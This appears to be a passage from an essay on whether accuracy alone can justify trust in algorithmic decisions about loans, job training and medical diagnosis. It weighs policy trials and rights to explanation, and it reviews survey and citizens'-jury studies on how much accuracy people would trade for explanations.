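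Tests on old records assume that organisations will go on treating people as they did before. An accurate model of pneumonia deaths could have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home, because the records showed that few of them died, but they had survived because they received intensive care. Even if treatment stays the same, an organisation can't decide what to do from an accurate prediction alone. A job centre with 100 places on a training course could have exactly correct risk scores for every jobseeker and still not know who should get the places.

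| Group | Long-term unemployment without the course | With the course | Cases prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Medium risk | 40% | 25% | 15 |

If the job centre gives the course places to the people with the highest scores, it wastes most of those places. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the model predicts who will stay unemployed, not who will benefit from the course.

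### Testing the policy instead of the prediction

A defender of the reliability argument can reply that the job centre should test its policy. It could randomly assign people to two procedures, one that gives out places by score and one that leaves the choice to counsellors, and then count how many in each group find work. Researchers test drugs this way even when nobody knows how the drugs work. A trial could expose the mistake about the course, and a carefully supervised one could have exposed the mistake about asthma.

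This is a good reply, but it changes what the argument proves. Random assignment is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so the trial establishes a causal claim, namely that using the scores changes how many people find work. The argument now depends on causal knowledge about the policy, though not on a causal explanation of each decision. It also depends on people to choose what the trial measures and to decide whether the results are good enough, even if they never open an individual file.

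A trial result can also go out of date. A drug's composition stays the same after its trial, but banks refit their models and applicants learn what raises their scores. Someone who knows why a policy worked can better judge whether it will work under new conditions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo et al., 2022) uses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that we get without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism may work well until a patient takes it with another drug. Similarly, two AI systems that researchers have tested only separately could fail when a hospital uses one to diagnose patients and the other to decide who gets a scarce treatment.

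The outcome a trial measures also matters. With the bank's margins, refusing eight people who would have repaid still raises profits if it avoids one default. A trial that measured profits could count this as a success, though the eight people would disagree. They also can't run the trial themselves, so their trust in the model can be no more justified than their trust in whoever ran it.

### Whether the bank owes her reasons anyway

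Some philosophers think organisations owe people reasons however well a policy performs. Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People have to live under institutions that hold power over them, and need to understand those institutions' rules to look after their own interests. An applicant who knows a bank's rules can plan for her next application, and can object if the rules are unfair or were applied wrongly.

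David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they make decisions about, and that using an opaque system can violate these duties. Roughly, the bank must take care to base its decision on things that are actually relevant to the applicant's case. If so, sending her an explanation wouldn't be enough, because the bank itself must know what it is basing its decision on.

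High accuracy doesn't answer either argument. Suppose that people who apply for loans in the middle of the night default more often, and a bank's model uses this to predict defaults more accurately. An applicant who works night shifts could accept that the model is accurate and still say that the hour she applied is no reason to refuse her. The bank might reply that if it ignored the hour, it would wrongly refuse more people overall. That may be a good answer, but the bank can give it only if it knows that the hour counted against her and is willing to tell her.

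Whether this makes reasons a condition for trust depends on what she is trusting the bank to do. If she trusts it only to predict defaults accurately, good test results can justify her trust without any explanation. If she trusts it to judge her by considerations it could defend to her, its accuracy is poor evidence that it does so. She needs to know the considerations, or at least that someone independent has examined them. The normative claim is therefore false for the first kind of trust and much more plausible for the second.

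### A double standard for machines

Human decisions are opaque too. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people who demand transparency from algorithms are applying a double standard, since nobody can describe the processes in a judge's or a doctor's brain. The reasons people give may also be inaccurate. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. When the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons, most participants didn't notice and explained a choice they hadn't made. A loan officer could also be wrong about why she refused someone.

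Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that in some situations, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One argument for this is scale. If one of a bank's 50 loan officers is prejudiced against people who work at night, she affects about 2% of such applicants, and they may get a different officer next time. A model with the same fault affects all of them every time they apply. What influences a model is also easier to find out. An analyst can run the same file through it twice with one entry changed, but an officer would remember the first version.

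These considerations support stricter testing of models more clearly than they support a personal explanation for every applicant. They are also no excuse for bad human decisions. If a bank owes an applicant reasons when a model refuses her, it seems to owe her reasons when a loan officer does too. Credit law in the United States requires reasons in both cases.

How harshly people judge machines depends partly on whether they have just been thinking about human faults. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Participants estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, both if AI made the decision and if human recruiters did.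 The researchers randomly varied which question came first.

People who had first considered AI worried more about human recruiters, and those who had first considered human recruiters worried less about AI, so the comparison favored AI in both cases. The university doesn't report how large the effects were, and worrying about discrimination isn't the same as lacking trust. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with surveys that cover only machines.

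Researcher Florian Stoeckel warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. Trust gained this way would be unwarranted, because it would rise whether or not the system was any good.

### What people give up for accuracy

Most people say they want explanations of automated decisions. In seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, Nussberger and colleagues examined how much people value these explanations and how much accuracy they would sacrifice for them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in a representative American sample rated the importance of being able to understand AI decisions at 3.70 on average. The British average was 3.68. People valued explanations more when the stakes were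 high or the AI was allocating something scarce, and they still valued them when a system was 90% accurate.

In two of the studies, participants used a slider to indicate their preference between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more when stakes were high, which is also when they most wanted explanations.

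The average preference for accuracy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many answers probably favoured explanations. The extremes were also unrealistic. A refused applicant might give up two points of accuracy for an explanation without wanting a system that is never right. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing.

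People can also give more considered answers if they have time to learn about the subject. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, the second matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and the third beat the experts but explained nothing.

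| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a kidney that her body won't reject, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also doubted that there is always one best person for a job. They worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge it.

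Loans seem closer to recruitment than to strokes, since a refused applicant can try again and may suspect bias. But the choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between the medical cases and the others. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and from someone who supports people after strokes. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. If a rejected job applicant had spoken, the jurors might have cared even more about explanations.

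Explanations often don't reduce accuracy, though all these choices assume they do. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model may do about as well as a complicated one. Organisations may also claim that a system is more complex than it is. Nussberger and colleagues recall that officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" when a plan for distributing Covid vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

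### Accuracy, appeals and the presence of a person

Two other surveys compared accuracy with human involvement using conjoint experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between two options whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked roughly 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose between AI-assisted systems for issuing work visas and parking permits. Officials had little discretion over parking permits based on where people lived, but a lot over those based on people's needs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to or subtracted from the chance that people would choose a system.

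| Feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy mattered far more than an official's involvement, which had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level only for visas. Involving an official also did little to make up for low accuracy. But the right to appeal mattered at least as much as raising accuracy from 80% to 90%. People seem to have cared more about being able to challenge a decision than about having an official involved in making it.

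The low figure for information concerns whether details of the algorithm are available on request. These are much less useful to an applicant than the reasons for her own refusal, so the figure doesn't show that people are indifferent to explanations. The result for discretion is more surprising, because human involvement mattered least where officials had the most discretion. If people want officials involved to make exceptions, it should have mattered most there. Perhaps respondents feared favouritism, but the experiment didn't test this.

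In medicine, the presence of a person matters more. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 adults in the United States, who chose between imaginary visits to a clinic where an AI system would diagnose a rash. The presence of a clinician made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. An AI better than a specialist raised that likelihood by 32.5 points compared with one worse than a general practitioner. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points. Participants' ratings of their trust in the diagnosis followed much the same pattern.

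Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on how good the AI is to begin with. Replacing a bad system with one as good as a general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Improving the AI further, to better than a specialist, added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. A hospital whose AI is already fairly good might therefore win more patients' trust by adding a clinician than by improving the AI, even if improving the AI would do more for their health.

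These figures also give a rough test of whether people accept AI only when a clinician is involved. In this design, an effect of 18.4 points means that when only one of two visits included a clinician, people chose that visit about 68% of the time. They chose the visit without a clinician the other 32% of the time, usually because something else about it was better. If a clinician were a strict condition, the 32% would be close to zero.

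The test isn't conclusive, because participants had to choose one of the two visits. They also knew how accurate each AI was, which patients rarely do. Since the experiment didn't vary whether patients got an explanation, it can't show how much accuracy they would give up to get one.
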